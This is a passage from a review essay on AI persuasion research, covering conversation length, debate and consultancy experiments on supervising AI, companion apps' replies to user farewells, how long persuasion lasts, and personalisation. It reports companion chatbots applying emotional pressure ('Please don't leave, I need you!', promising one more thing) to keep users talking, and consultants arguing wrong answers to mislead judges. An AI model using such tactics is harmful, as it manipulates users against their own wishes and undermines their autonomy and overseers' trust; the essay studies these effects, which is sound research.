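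The opposite error can occur if people who find an assistant interesting both stay longer and change their minds more. Long conversations will then look persuasive even when the last few rounds add nothing. The assistant can also affect the length. If it stops arguing as soon as the user agrees, its successful conversations will be shorter than its failed ones. The same problem affects any comparison of Blitzcrank's two groups, because only one group chose when to stop.

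Many recent experiments let participants choose when to end the conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested whether disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade makes it less persuasive. After two required rounds, a button let participants move on, but they could continue for up to six rounds in total. Comparing everyone who got the disclosure with everyone who didn't is safe, because it includes conversations of every length. But if the disclosure makes suspicious people leave after round two, those who still reach round six will be unusually trusting, and a researcher who compares only six-round conversations will be comparing different kinds of people.

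Researchers would have to assign conversation length at random to learn how it affects confidence. If they gave 50 of the 100 users two rounds and the other 50 five, each group would contain about 20 persuadable users and 30 immovable ones. Average confidence in the two-round group would be 0.66. The five-round group's average would depend on how the persuadable users' confidence changed in rounds three to five. The original data don't include this, because none of those users reached round three. If their confidence stayed at 0.9, the group would also average 0.66, and length would have no effect. If it fell back to 0.8, the group would average 0.62, and the extra rounds would have lowered confidence.

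Participants in such a trial shouldn't know in advance how many rounds they will get, because they may write differently if they do. Some people in the long group will quit early, and researchers must still count them in that group to avoid bringing back the selection bias that random assignment is meant to remove. Required rounds may also irritate people in a way that chosen rounds do not. To avoid this, researchers could ask everyone after round two whether they want to continue, then let a random half of those who say yes do so. This would measure the effect of extra rounds on people who want them, but not on those who prefer to stop.

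### What an extra round adds

The study closest to this trial is a 2025 randomised comparison of conversations and static messages by Hackenburg and colleagues. With GPT-4o, the static message had an effect of 6.1 points, and conversation added 2.94. With the larger GPT-4.5, the static message had an effect of 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.60. The paper reports these gains as 41% and 52%. The 52% matches the point estimates, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so one of the GPT-4o numbers is probably a misprint.

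On these figures, a single message has about two thirds of the effect of a whole conversation. The conversations averaged seven rounds, so if each opening message persuaded people about as well as the static message did, the other six rounds added roughly half a point each. This estimate is rough because the opening messages differed from the static message and participants chose how long to stay, between two and ten rounds.

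*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) found no such advantage for conversation. Its 200 participants answered five yes-or-no questions in Hebrew about Israeli policy, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Half had a human partner and half had a bot running on GPT-4. In each half, 50 people read one paragraph per question from their partner, and the other 50 chatted with their partner on Telegram until they felt they had dealt with all five questions. People who chatted with the bot changed 19.2% of their answers, and people who read its paragraphs changed 18.4%. With human partners, the figures were 23.6% for chatting and 21.2% for reading.

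Havin and Kleinman conclude that reading a paragraph was as good as talking, but their study is too small to establish this. Even if we treat each person's five answers as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the bot's 0.8-point difference runs from about −6 to +8 points. The smaller advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues report, 41%, would be about 7.5 points here, just inside that range. The two studies measured different things, so the conversion is inexact, but their results don't clearly contradict each other.

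The study's measure may also have hidden some persuasion because it counted every changed answer, including changes away from the partner's view. The researchers also gave the bot random opinions, so it must often have agreed with the participant from the start, leaving them no reason to switch. People changed their answers more often when they disagreed with their partner at first, especially in live conversations.

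This bot may have given participants less information than the ones in Britain did. A second model condensed each of the bot's messages and rephrased it in the participant's own style, and one chat had to cover five subjects. If conversations persuade more because they carry more information, a bot that provides little information has no great advantage over a paragraph. That might also be why Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction.

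Participants' confidence in their own answers rose significantly after chats with the bot but not after reading its paragraphs. Havin and Kleinman take this as a sign that conversation makes people surer of their position, whether or not they change it. But in the better of the two statistical models they compared, confidence rose by the same amount in both conditions.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, participants in the control condition all completed five turns and rated how far they accepted the argument after each one. Acceptance rose after the first turn but did not differ significantly between turns three and four, or between four and five. A small rise in these later turns could still have gone undetected. Nobody could leave early, so convinced people dropping out can't explain the levelling off. The pattern resembles the one in Moore and colleagues' experiment, where most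 of the movement came after the first message.

The contests between AI and expert humans suggest that the number of rounds matters less than what is said in them. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations averaged 6.4 rounds with the AI limited to short, slow replies and 6.5 with the unrestricted AI, which was much more persuasive. The coached debaters were as persuasive as the slow AI, but their conversations averaged only 4.7 rounds, about a quarter fewer. Jones and colleagues also found that longer conversations were not more persuasive.

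None of these experiments randomly assigned the number of rounds and then measured belief, so Havin and Kleinman ask for studies that systematically vary the length of the interaction.

### When a judge decides to stop

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves have thought more carefully about when a conversation ends. They use two formats, debate and consultancy. In a debate, two debaters defend opposing answers to a question before a judge, who often can't see the evidence. In consultancy, the judge hears from one consultant, who may be defending the wrong answer. Consultancy resembles an ordinary conversation with an assistant that is defending a position.

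In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an early experiment with human judges, debates between humans took significantly fewer rounds than debates between AI systems or consultancies of either kind. The paper measures how much a judge learns in bits:

information gained = log₂(*p*_end / *p*_start),

where the two *p*s are the probabilities that the judge gives to the correct answer at the end and at the start. A judge who goes from 50% to 80% in two rounds gains 0.68 bits, or 0.34 per round. The gain is negative for a judge who moves towards the wrong answer.

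A judge can use the same measure to decide when to stop. Suppose her score is the logarithm of the probability she finally gives to the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty for each round. She is 80% sure now, and expects that another round has a two-thirds chance of leaving her 90% sure and a one-third chance of leaving her 60% sure. Before the penalty, her expected score is −0.72 if she stops now and −0.64 if she continues for another round, a gain of about 0.09 bits. She should continue if the penalty is 0.05 bits and stop if it is 0.1.

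She has to guess what the next round would bring. If a consultant has left out the fact that would change her mind, she may see no reason to go on. The more convincing the consultant's first message is, the less she expects to learn from a second, even if the answer is wrong. A user who says "that makes sense, thanks" and closes the window is in the same position. Users don't pay by the round, but each round takes time.

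*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) cites a 2023 finding that human judges tended to end debates and consultancies too early. To prevent this, its researchers fixed the length at three rounds, which let the judge step in twice. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also used three rounds. Its human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 in tasks that took about 11 minutes each. In the consultancy format, they could respond to the AI consultant's opening case before it followed up and then summed up. Fixing the length makes the conversations comparable, but the experiment then can't show when people would have stopped.

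The 2024 researchers also ran debates and consultancies of up to six rounds with language models as judges. This is a fairly clean test of length because the researchers set the number of rounds and no judge could leave. In debates, accuracy was highest after one or two rounds, and weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after that. The researchers suspect that the debater defending the wrong answer became more persuasive as the debate went on.

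In consultancy, judges became more accurate in later rounds, even though correct and incorrect consultants both became less persuasive. This can happen if incorrect consultants' persuasiveness falls more. Suppose judges believe correct consultants 90% of the time after one round and incorrect ones 70%. If the two are equally common, the judges are right in (90 + 30)/2 = 60% of cases. If the figures later fall to 85% and 55%, accuracy rises to (85 + 45)/2 = 65%. The researchers attribute the improvement to judges becoming less sycophantic towards the consultant when they asked more questions.

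These judges were models, so people may not also become harder to mislead as they ask more questions. In the charity conversations that Jaipersaud and colleagues studied, simulated listeners behaved quite differently from people. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that some experiments make consultancy artificially weak by having the consultant defend an answer it would not otherwise give. Later rounds might do less to expose an assistant that chose the wrong answer itself.

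### Pressure at goodbye

The judge decides to stop on her own, but some commercial apps try to change a user's decision to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how apps that offer friendship, romance or emotional support respond when a user says goodbye.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell such as "gtg", and the share was above half in some of the longest conversations. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to announce that they are leaving. Some of this pattern could arise without any difference in engagement, because they searched every message for farewell words and a longer conversation had more chances to contain one. Also, if a user said goodbye but was drawn back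 in, the messages after the farewell would make the conversation longer.

Next, the researchers tested six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then said something like "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the apps' replies into types of emotional pressure. The most common type was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back.

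PolyBuzz applied some kind of pressure in 59% of its replies to farewells, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average without Flourish, and the average across all 1,200 farewells is 31%. The abstract describes these farewells as "real", although a model wrote the user's side of the conversation.

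To test whether the pressure works, the researchers had 1,161 Americans chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five kinds of pressure, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
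| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |

All five kinds of pressure kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's claim that they raised engagement "by up to 14×" must refer to the number of messages, since the most effective reply increased the time spent about sixfold and the number of words about sevenfold.

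People often stayed longer without wanting to. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant replied at least once more, and about three quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, and one offered to come back after 8 p.m. When told there was one more thing, participants nearly always asked what it was. Statistically, curiosity and anger helped explain why people kept writing, but enjoyment and guilt did not.

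In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned 1,160 people to talk with the companion for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying farewell. The companion then replied with either a neutral goodbye or the promise of one more thing. The promise kept people talking longer, and the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to its effect. Research on belief lacks this kind of random assignment, but this experiment measured how long people stayed, and the companion wasn't arguing for anything. The researchers say that much longer or more intimate conversations could strengthen other tactics, particularly those that depend on guilt.

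The most effective tactic, promising one more thing, also did the least harm to the company. Another 1,137 people each read one of these endings and rated the imaginary company behind the app. Begging and physical restraint made them more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others. The promise of one more thing did neither, although people still rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore have little reason to drop the tactic.

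Such a hook is manipulative because it gives the user no reason for staying that they can inspect. It could affect what the user believes if an assistant with a case to argue used the extra rounds to argue it. If later rounds add as little as the evidence above suggests, the user may mainly lose time. But a judge who would have stopped too early might benefit from a third round, so keeping people longer isn't harmful in itself. An assistant could say that it has left out the strongest objection to its answer and let the user decide whether to hear it.

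All of this evidence comes from fairly short conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues capped theirs at ten rounds in both years, and they doubt that people would discuss politics with an AI system for even that long without being paid. A user who talks to an AI companion for hours every night is far outside this range, so their beliefs may not level off as other people's did after a few rounds.

### What remains afterwards

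David Rand was a senior author of both the British political experiments and a related set on the 2024 American election. He said around half the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States, according to an AFP report in the newspaper Vanguard.

The figures in the British paper are lower than "around half". Hackenburg and colleagues found that a month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the effect remained for conversations on a set of ten issues and 42% for those on a much wider set. In the American experiment, the assistant moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris, so a third of the effect would be a little over one point.

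For the 2026 contests, the researchers waited five to ten months. Of the roughly 4,000 people in the three experiments on political attitudes, 2,782 rated their attitudes again.

| Persuader | Effect at once (points) | Effect after 5–10 months (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

At follow-up, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, whose effect was no longer detectable. Follow-ups can have the same selection problem as comparisons of conversations of different lengths, because people choose whether to return. But people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human, and the AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between people who did and didn't return.

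Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than the humans'. Its long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of objections, and earlier research suggests that opinions formed with little thought don't last. They found no sign of faster fading: the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. Both percentages are very uncertain, with confidence intervals of 3% to 26% for the AI and 0% to 26% for the humans.

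The effect seems to fade more slowly over time. If 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only 1% would be left after five months and practically nothing after ten. Even the lower end of the AI's range is above that. The comparison is loose because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and different people, but it suggests that much of the change fades within weeks and some of it lasts. As with changes during a conversation, the average may not describe any individual. A remaining effect of 1.9 points could mean that everyone kept a seventh of their change, or that one person in seven kept all of it.

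The researchers also argue that an effect lasting for months is unlikely to come from people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is a good argument about the 1.9 points that lasted, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may have come from politeness.

The effect on behaviour was even less durable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate to charity. By then, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on donations, although both had increased the original donations.

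One small experiment gives some evidence that a chatbot's effect on moral judgements lasted for two weeks, but not that it grew. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) measured how far people's judgements moved in the direction the chatbot argued for, as a proportion of their first ratings. The average shift was 0.087 just after the conversation and 0.158 two weeks later. But the same people's average shift after a neutral conversation also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. Relative to that baseline, the effect hardly changed, going from 0.107 to 0.128. With about 45 people at the follow-up, the two-week effect could easily be anything from near zero to 0.25.

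How much of a change in belief lasts also depends on what people hear next. In a study by Costello and colleagues, a second, corrective conversation undid the conspiracy beliefs that the assistant had promoted. Outside the study, users may never hear a correction, or they may return to the same assistant and hear the original argument again. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the practical consequences may depend on how often people talk to such systems.

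Researchers could test whether longer conversations have a larger lasting effect by randomly assigning people to two rounds or five and asking for the same rating a month later. Talking to GPT-4o had a 2.9-point advantage over a static message, which would shrink to about 1.2 points if both effects fell to 40% of their original size after a month. More of the advantage would remain if replying helps people remember the argument, and less if the extra points came from people being agreeable to a persistent partner.

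## How an assistant adapts to one user, and how much that adds

Researchers call it personalisation when an assistant chooses or words its arguments based on what it knows about the user. An assistant that talks with the same person for months could do this by learning what that person believes. It would need a user model, a running estimate of the user's beliefs, and a way to turn that estimate into arguments. Persona, the algorithm that Tang and colleagues tested on their Blitzcrank data, builds a user model but does not choose arguments.

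### How Persona estimates what a user believes

Persona starts with a short list of statements and treats each combination of them that a user might believe as a possible user model. The paper's worked example uses three abstract statements, which could stand for the claims that Blitzcrank's venue is suitable, that its hall seats 300, and that it has parking. Theo might think each one true or false, which gives 2³ = 8 possible user models. In one, he believes all three. In another, he believes that the hall seats 300 but that the venue has no parking and is therefore unsuitable.

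Before the conversation, Persona has no information about Theo, so it gives each of the eight possible user models a probability of 0.125. Blitzcrank then argues that the hall seats 300 and that a hall of that size makes the venue suitable. Theo rates the argument 0.6.

Persona converts this rating into a probability before using it, because people use rating scales differently. A cautious person may give 0.3 to an argument they think is as likely true as false, while a generous person gives it 0.7. The parameter *s* is the rating the user gives such an argument. The parameter *r*, which is at least 1, sets how closely the user's other ratings cluster around *s*. When *s* is 0.5 and *r* is 1, ratings and probabilities are the same. If *r* is 2 instead, a user who thinks an argument is 90% likely to be true rates it only 0.82, and one who thinks it 10% likely rates it 0.18. Tang and colleagues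 borrow this pattern from prospect theory, a psychological theory of decisions under risk in which people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

If σ is the user's rating, the probability *p* is

*p* = ½ + ½ × ((σ − *s*) / (1 − *s*))^(1/*r*) when σ is above *s*, and

*p* = ½ − ½ × ((*s* − σ) / *s*)^(1/*r*) when it is not.

With *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1.5, Theo's rating of 0.6 becomes

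*p* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1 / 0.5)^(1/1.5) ≈ 0.67.

If he were a generous rater with *s* = 0.7, the same 0.6 would mean a probability of only 0.36.

Next, Persona shares out the 0.67 among the possible user models that fit the argument, meaning those in which all its premises are true. It shares out the remaining 0.33 among the rest. Within each set, the models keep their earlier proportions:

new *P*(*m*) = *p* × *P*(*m*) / *P*(all models that fit) if *m* fits the argument, and

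new *P*(*m*) = (1 − *p*) × *P*(*m*) / *P*(all models that don't fit) if it does not.

Two of the eight models fit Blitzcrank's argument, one with parking and one without. Their probabilities rise from 0.125 to 0.335 each, and those of the other six fall to 0.055 each. Tang and colleagues call this a Bayesian update. Philosophers call it Jeffrey's rule, which reduces to the ordinary Bayesian rule when the user becomes certain of the argument (*p* = 1).

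Theo answers that there is no parking and that a venue without parking is unsuitable. In the example, this counterargument has a probability of 0.9, and Persona updates again.

| Suitable? | Seats 300? | Parking? | Start | After Blitzcrank's argument | After Theo's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.038 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.125 | 0.335 | 0.038 |
| no | yes | no | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
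| no | no | no | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
| Each of the other four models | | | 0.125 | 0.055 | 0.006 |

Persona estimates how strongly Theo believes the venue is suitable by adding up the probabilities of the four models in which it is. This estimate fell from 0.78 after Blitzcrank's argument to 0.09 after Theo's reply.

The rule has an odd side effect. Persona's estimate that Theo believes the hall seats 300 falls from 0.78 to 0.53, even though his reply did not mention the hall. Blitzcrank had used the number of seats to argue that the venue was suitable, so when Theo rejects that conclusion, Persona lowers its estimate for the seats as well.

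An assistant could use the last column to decide what to say next. Of the total probability of the models with parking, 78% belongs to those in which the venue is suitable. For the models in which the hall seats 300, the figure is only 14%. Convincing Theo that there is parking should therefore raise his belief that the venue is suitable from 0.09 to 0.78, while convincing him that the hall seats 300 would raise it only to 0.14. Tang and colleagues leave this step to future work. They used Persona to predict what people already thought, so their results cannot show whether arguments chosen this way would persuade anyone.

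### How well Persona predicted people's rankings

Participants in the Blitzcrank study ranked four possible user models after every round. For each participant, Persona tried 72 combinations of *s* and *r*, kept the one that best reproduced the rankings so far, and used it to predict the next ranking. The researchers scored each prediction with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

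They paid most attention to correlations of at least 0.75. With four items and no ties, a prediction reaches that level only if it has the order exactly right or swaps two neighbouring items. Four of the 24 possible orders qualify, so random guessing would succeed for about 17% of people. The table shows the share of the 184 participants for whom each method succeeded.

| Method | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
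|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.375 | 0.391 | 0.408 | 0.467 |
| Same *s* and *r* for everyone | 0.353 | 0.359 | 0.337 | 0.451 |
| No *s* or *r*, ratings used as they are | 0.326 | 0.353 | 0.380 | 0.451 |
| Better of two older methods | 0.261 | 0.266 | 0.364 | 0.359 |

Persona did far better than guessing, but it was still wrong for more than half the participants in round five. It improved as conversations went on, but the two simpler versions improved at least as much. The improvement therefore probably came from seeing more of the conversation or from people's rankings becoming more settled, and learning how each person uses a rating scale probably contributed little.

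By round five, Persona succeeded for 86 people and each simpler version for 83. Neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.640 and 0.426). The tests were one-sided, so the 0.640 means that the version with the same *s* and *r* for everyone had a slightly better average correlation than Persona. Persona's lead in rounds two to four was significant, although three of the six p-values were between 0.04 and 0.05. The last rise, from 0.408 to 0.467, comes entirely from people who had a fifth round, because the researchers reused everyone else's round-four results.

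Tang and colleagues also had the methods rank the arguments by how strongly participants believed them. Persona was no better at this than the version without *s* and *r* (*p* = 0.569). Most of Persona's performance seems to come from the updating rule, and the personal parameters add a little in the middle of a conversation.

Persona would be hard to use in an ordinary chat. Users don't rate each message they read, and someone would have to translate their sentences into logical statements before the algorithm could use them.

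### Rehearsing on a simulated user

A simulated user doesn't need ratings because it reads ordinary language. If the simulation were accurate, an assistant could test several arguments on it and send the real person whichever worked best.

Moore and colleagues built each simulated user around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of others. For instance, a user who comes to believe that short videos reduce attention spans becomes more likely to believe that social media are making people stupid. The researchers made networks for 27 claims, with an average of 3.45 supporting beliefs each. A language model splits each message to the user into separate points and identifies which beliefs each point bears on. A formula nudges those beliefs up or down, and the language model writes a reply that matches the updated beliefs. Some simulated users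 respond to logic, some to emotion and some to authority.

The alternative is to tell a language model to play a person. The researchers used another model, GPT-5.4, to score how human the persuaded party seemed in conversations. The network-based user scored 81.3 out of 100, the plain language model 64.7, and real people 80.0. Since the network-based user scored higher than real people, the score partly reflects how GPT-5.4 represents people.

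A harder test compared the simulations with 76 real people who had discussed one of the claims. The network-based user predicted these people's final beliefs, and the changes in their related beliefs, with an average error of 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain language model's error was nearly the same, at 0.145. Using the responses of another real person with similar starting beliefs as the prediction gave an error of 0.151. Knowing someone's starting beliefs apparently leaves considerable uncertainty about how they will react.

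The simulations differed more in how they handled bad arguments. Moore and colleagues wrote a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true or false. It moved the plain language model more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one example, about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, repetition raised the simulated belief from 3 to 92 out of 100, while GPT-5 left it at 3. Of the six persuaders tested, the naive one ranked second with the plain language model and last with the network-based user.

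An assistant that practised on the plain language model would therefore learn to repeat itself. The network-based user is better to practise on, but nobody has yet shown that persuaders who do well against it also do well with people. It also leaves out trust in the speaker and the feeling that an argument threatens one's identity. It simulates a type of person rather than a particular one, because the researchers only set its starting belief to low, medium or high and chose which kind of appeal it responds to. Moore and colleagues warn that better simulations could help people build more manipulative assistants as well as study them.

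Hackenburg and colleagues have already used a form of rehearsal with real participants by having a second model choose among their assistant's draft replies. In some versions, the second model also had information about the participant. Those versions were part of the largest test so far of how much such information adds to persuasion.

### How much personal information adds

In that test, some assistants received the participant's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of that rating. The researchers also trained models on conversations that included this information and nine further facts about the participant, such as age, ideology and party. They used the same facts to train the model that selected replies. Across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No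 single method added more than 1 point in any of the studies.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger figure. In the study, 900 people held ten-minute debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person debated either another participant or GPT-4, and some opponents received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

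The researchers compared each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal information. Personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. GPT-4 without the six facts raised them by 21.9%, and humans who had the facts lowered them by 15.7%, but neither of these differences was statistically significant. The study's other well-known figure is the same result in a different form. Odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

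1.812 / (1 + 1.812) ≈ 64.4%,

so, leaving ties aside, personalised GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time.

Neither figure measures the effect of personalisation, because GPT-4 with the facts differs from a human without them both in being an AI and in having the facts. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates their effect. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, and the researchers originally reported this difference as statistically significant (*P* = 0.04). *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixes a calculation error and gives the correct value as *P* = 0.07, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The researchers now say that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalisation gives GPT-4 an advantage.

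Each of the two groups had only 150 people, so the interval runs from slightly lower odds to more than double the odds. Salvi and colleagues also found that GPT-4's messages were very similar in features such as length, tone and analytical language, whether or not it had the six facts. If the facts did make GPT-4 more persuasive, they did so by changing the content in ways those features don't measure.

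The debate format may matter too. Participants argued for an assigned side, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4 they tended to move towards that side. Arguing for a position can convince the person who argues for it. Part of personalised GPT-4's apparent strength could come from limiting this self-persuasion, which an assistant would not face when a user asks it a question.

Jiang and colleagues gave their personalised chatbot much more information about each participant. Besides demographic details, it received a one-sentence self-description, ratings of the participant's openness to change and need for closure, answers to three survey questions on related issues, and the participant's own written opinion on the topic. Participants' opinions moved, in either direction, by 0.93 points on a five-point scale with this chatbot and by 0.87 with the standard one. The difference equals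 about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The researchers conclude that personalisation amplified changes in both the participants and the chatbots, but the evidence for the participants is weak. They tested each chatbot against the static statement rather than against the other chatbot, and neither test was statistically significant. Six people in the personalised group swapped positions with the chatbot, compared with one in the standard group, but with such small numbers the difference could be due to chance.

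The chatbot itself changed more clearly, by 1.48 points when personalised and by 1.19 when not. The gap between the two sides shrank by 1.89 points in the personalised group. Subtracting the chatbot's 1.48 leaves at least 0.41 points for the participants, compared with at least 0.56 in the standard group. Both figures are minimums, so they can't show that the personalised chatbot was less persuasive, but they aren't evidence that it was more persuasive. A chatbot that knows a user's opinion and reasons may also agree with them more readily.

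Experiments of this size could not reliably detect a gain as small as the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found. If people's changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, an experiment needs about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Salvi and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a very small benefit, even though its central estimate is large.

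### Putting an argument in the user's own terms

An assistant can also keep its arguments the same but explain them with comparisons from a user's job or hobbies. For a nurse, it might compare flood sensors to hospital ward monitors. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this in *Personalized to Persuade* with 407 people and GPT-5.4. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city considering an automatic flood barrier. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, at the cost of other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, talked with an assistant that presented counterarguments, and decided again.

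All the assistants used the same prepared counterarguments. Some framed them in terms of the participant's work, studies or hobbies, and said they were doing so. Some were warm, with praise and emojis. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Tailoring or warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive, but an assistant that combined them was about as persuasive as the plain one.

Persuasion here meant a change in participants' confidence in the experts' evaluation. Their decisions did not detectably differ between versions of the assistant. With every version, most of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, an effect so large that tailoring could hardly have added much to it.

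This is fairly good evidence that an analogy from someone's working life doesn't help by itself, because the researchers held the arguments constant. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that picks different arguments for different people. Telling users that an explanation draws on their background may also have seemed clumsy, since a nurse might wonder why a hospital came up in a discussion of a flood barrier.

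### Assistants that remember earlier conversations

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude store information about their users, so they can tailor answers without asking users to fill in a survey. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory in *Tailored to you*, a five-day study at Google DeepMind. The 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an assistant for advice on personal relationships, such as how to set boundaries. One group's assistant received summaries of its earlier conversations with the participant. A second group's assistant received a profile based on a long survey of the participant's personality, habits and life events. The control group's assistant started afresh each day.

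The trial measured how people felt about the assistant and how much they relied on it. The assistant did not argue for any position. After the first conversation, both personalised groups said they were less inclined than the control group to accept and act on its advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that an assistant that seems to know a user too soon may come across as presumptuous.

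That explanation works less well for the memory group, because its assistant had nothing to remember on the first day. Both this assistant and the survey group's had the same instructions on how to personalise, and the researchers acknowledge that these instructions may account for the difference. Telling a model to be personal can apparently make its advice less welcome even when it has no personal information.

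People in all three groups became more inclined to take the advice as the days went by. The survey group caught up faster than the control group, but the researchers estimated that about half of its initial gap remained on the fifth day. All three groups also came to see the assistant as more competent and to feel closer to it, at similar rates. Researchers who tested only a personalised assistant could easily have attributed these changes to personalisation.

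On the last day, participants judged an assistant's suggestions for unusual uses of a household item. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how many impossible suggestions they accepted. The memory group accepted on average about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group (*p* = 0.027), but this is weak evidence because it is one of many exploratory comparisons that the researchers did not correct for multiple testing. Accepting a plausible suggestion also isn't over-reliance, and may be sensible.

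The results were mostly null even though participants noticed the personalisation. Both groups rated their assistant as much more personal than the control group rated theirs. But the researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

Memory may still matter more over a longer period. The number of personal details people shared grew faster in the memory group than in the control group, which would give the assistant more and more to use. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which giving the assistant access to past chats made people more likely to see it as a friend rather than a tool, but did not make them enjoy it more. Neither trial tested whether an assistant that can draw on months of someone's conversations changes that person's beliefs more than one that can't.

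### Why the results disagree

The studies gave their assistants different information, compared them with different alternatives and measured different things.

| Study | What the assistant knew | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons; in some versions nine further facts | Same models without this information | +0.43 points, on an effect of 8.5 |
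| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without them | +48.7% in the odds, not significant |
| Jiang and colleagues | Demographics, self-portrait, attitudes, opinion and reasons | Standard chatbot | +0.06 on a five-point scale, ignoring direction |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies and hobbies | Same arguments without tailoring | Less persuasive when neutral in tone |
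| Akbulut and colleagues | Past chats or a long survey | Assistant with no memory | Less willingness to take advice at first |

#### The type of information

Personal information helps a persuader only if different people respond best to different arguments and the information reveals who responds to what. Suppose half of all users move by 10 points after an argument about cost and by 6 after one about fairness, and the other half do the reverse. Either argument on its own moves people by 8 points on average. An assistant that always chose correctly would move them by 10. If it chose correctly 60% of the time, it would move them by

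0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4

points, a gain of 0.4, which is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues measured. If everyone found the argument about cost more convincing, the assistant would gain nothing however much it knew about them.

Someone's age or employment status is probably a poor clue to which argument will persuade them. In a 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, tailoring political messages to people's demographics did not make the messages more persuasive. Teeny and Matz objected that this did not show that personalisation fails. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, Teeny and Matz argued that tailoring to a trait should help only if the trait matters to the person, so researchers should use deeper characteristics such as personality or moral values. Hackenburg and Margetts largely agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). They had tested one model and one way of instructing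 it, and had described their result as a likely lower bound.

Some evidence suggests that messages are more persuasive when they match a reader's deeper characteristics. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), ChatGPT wrote adverts, political appeals and health messages to match readers' personality, moral values or political orientation. Akbulut and colleagues report that these messages were significantly more influential than unpersonalised ones. Readers could not reply to the personalised messages.

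But the type of information can't be the whole explanation. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave their assistants each participant's own reasons for holding an opinion, which should be more useful than almost any personality score, and the gain was still below 1 point. Jiang and colleagues found no clear benefit from supplying both reasons and psychological traits. People may differ less than expected in what persuades them, or models may make poor use of the information they're given. These experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

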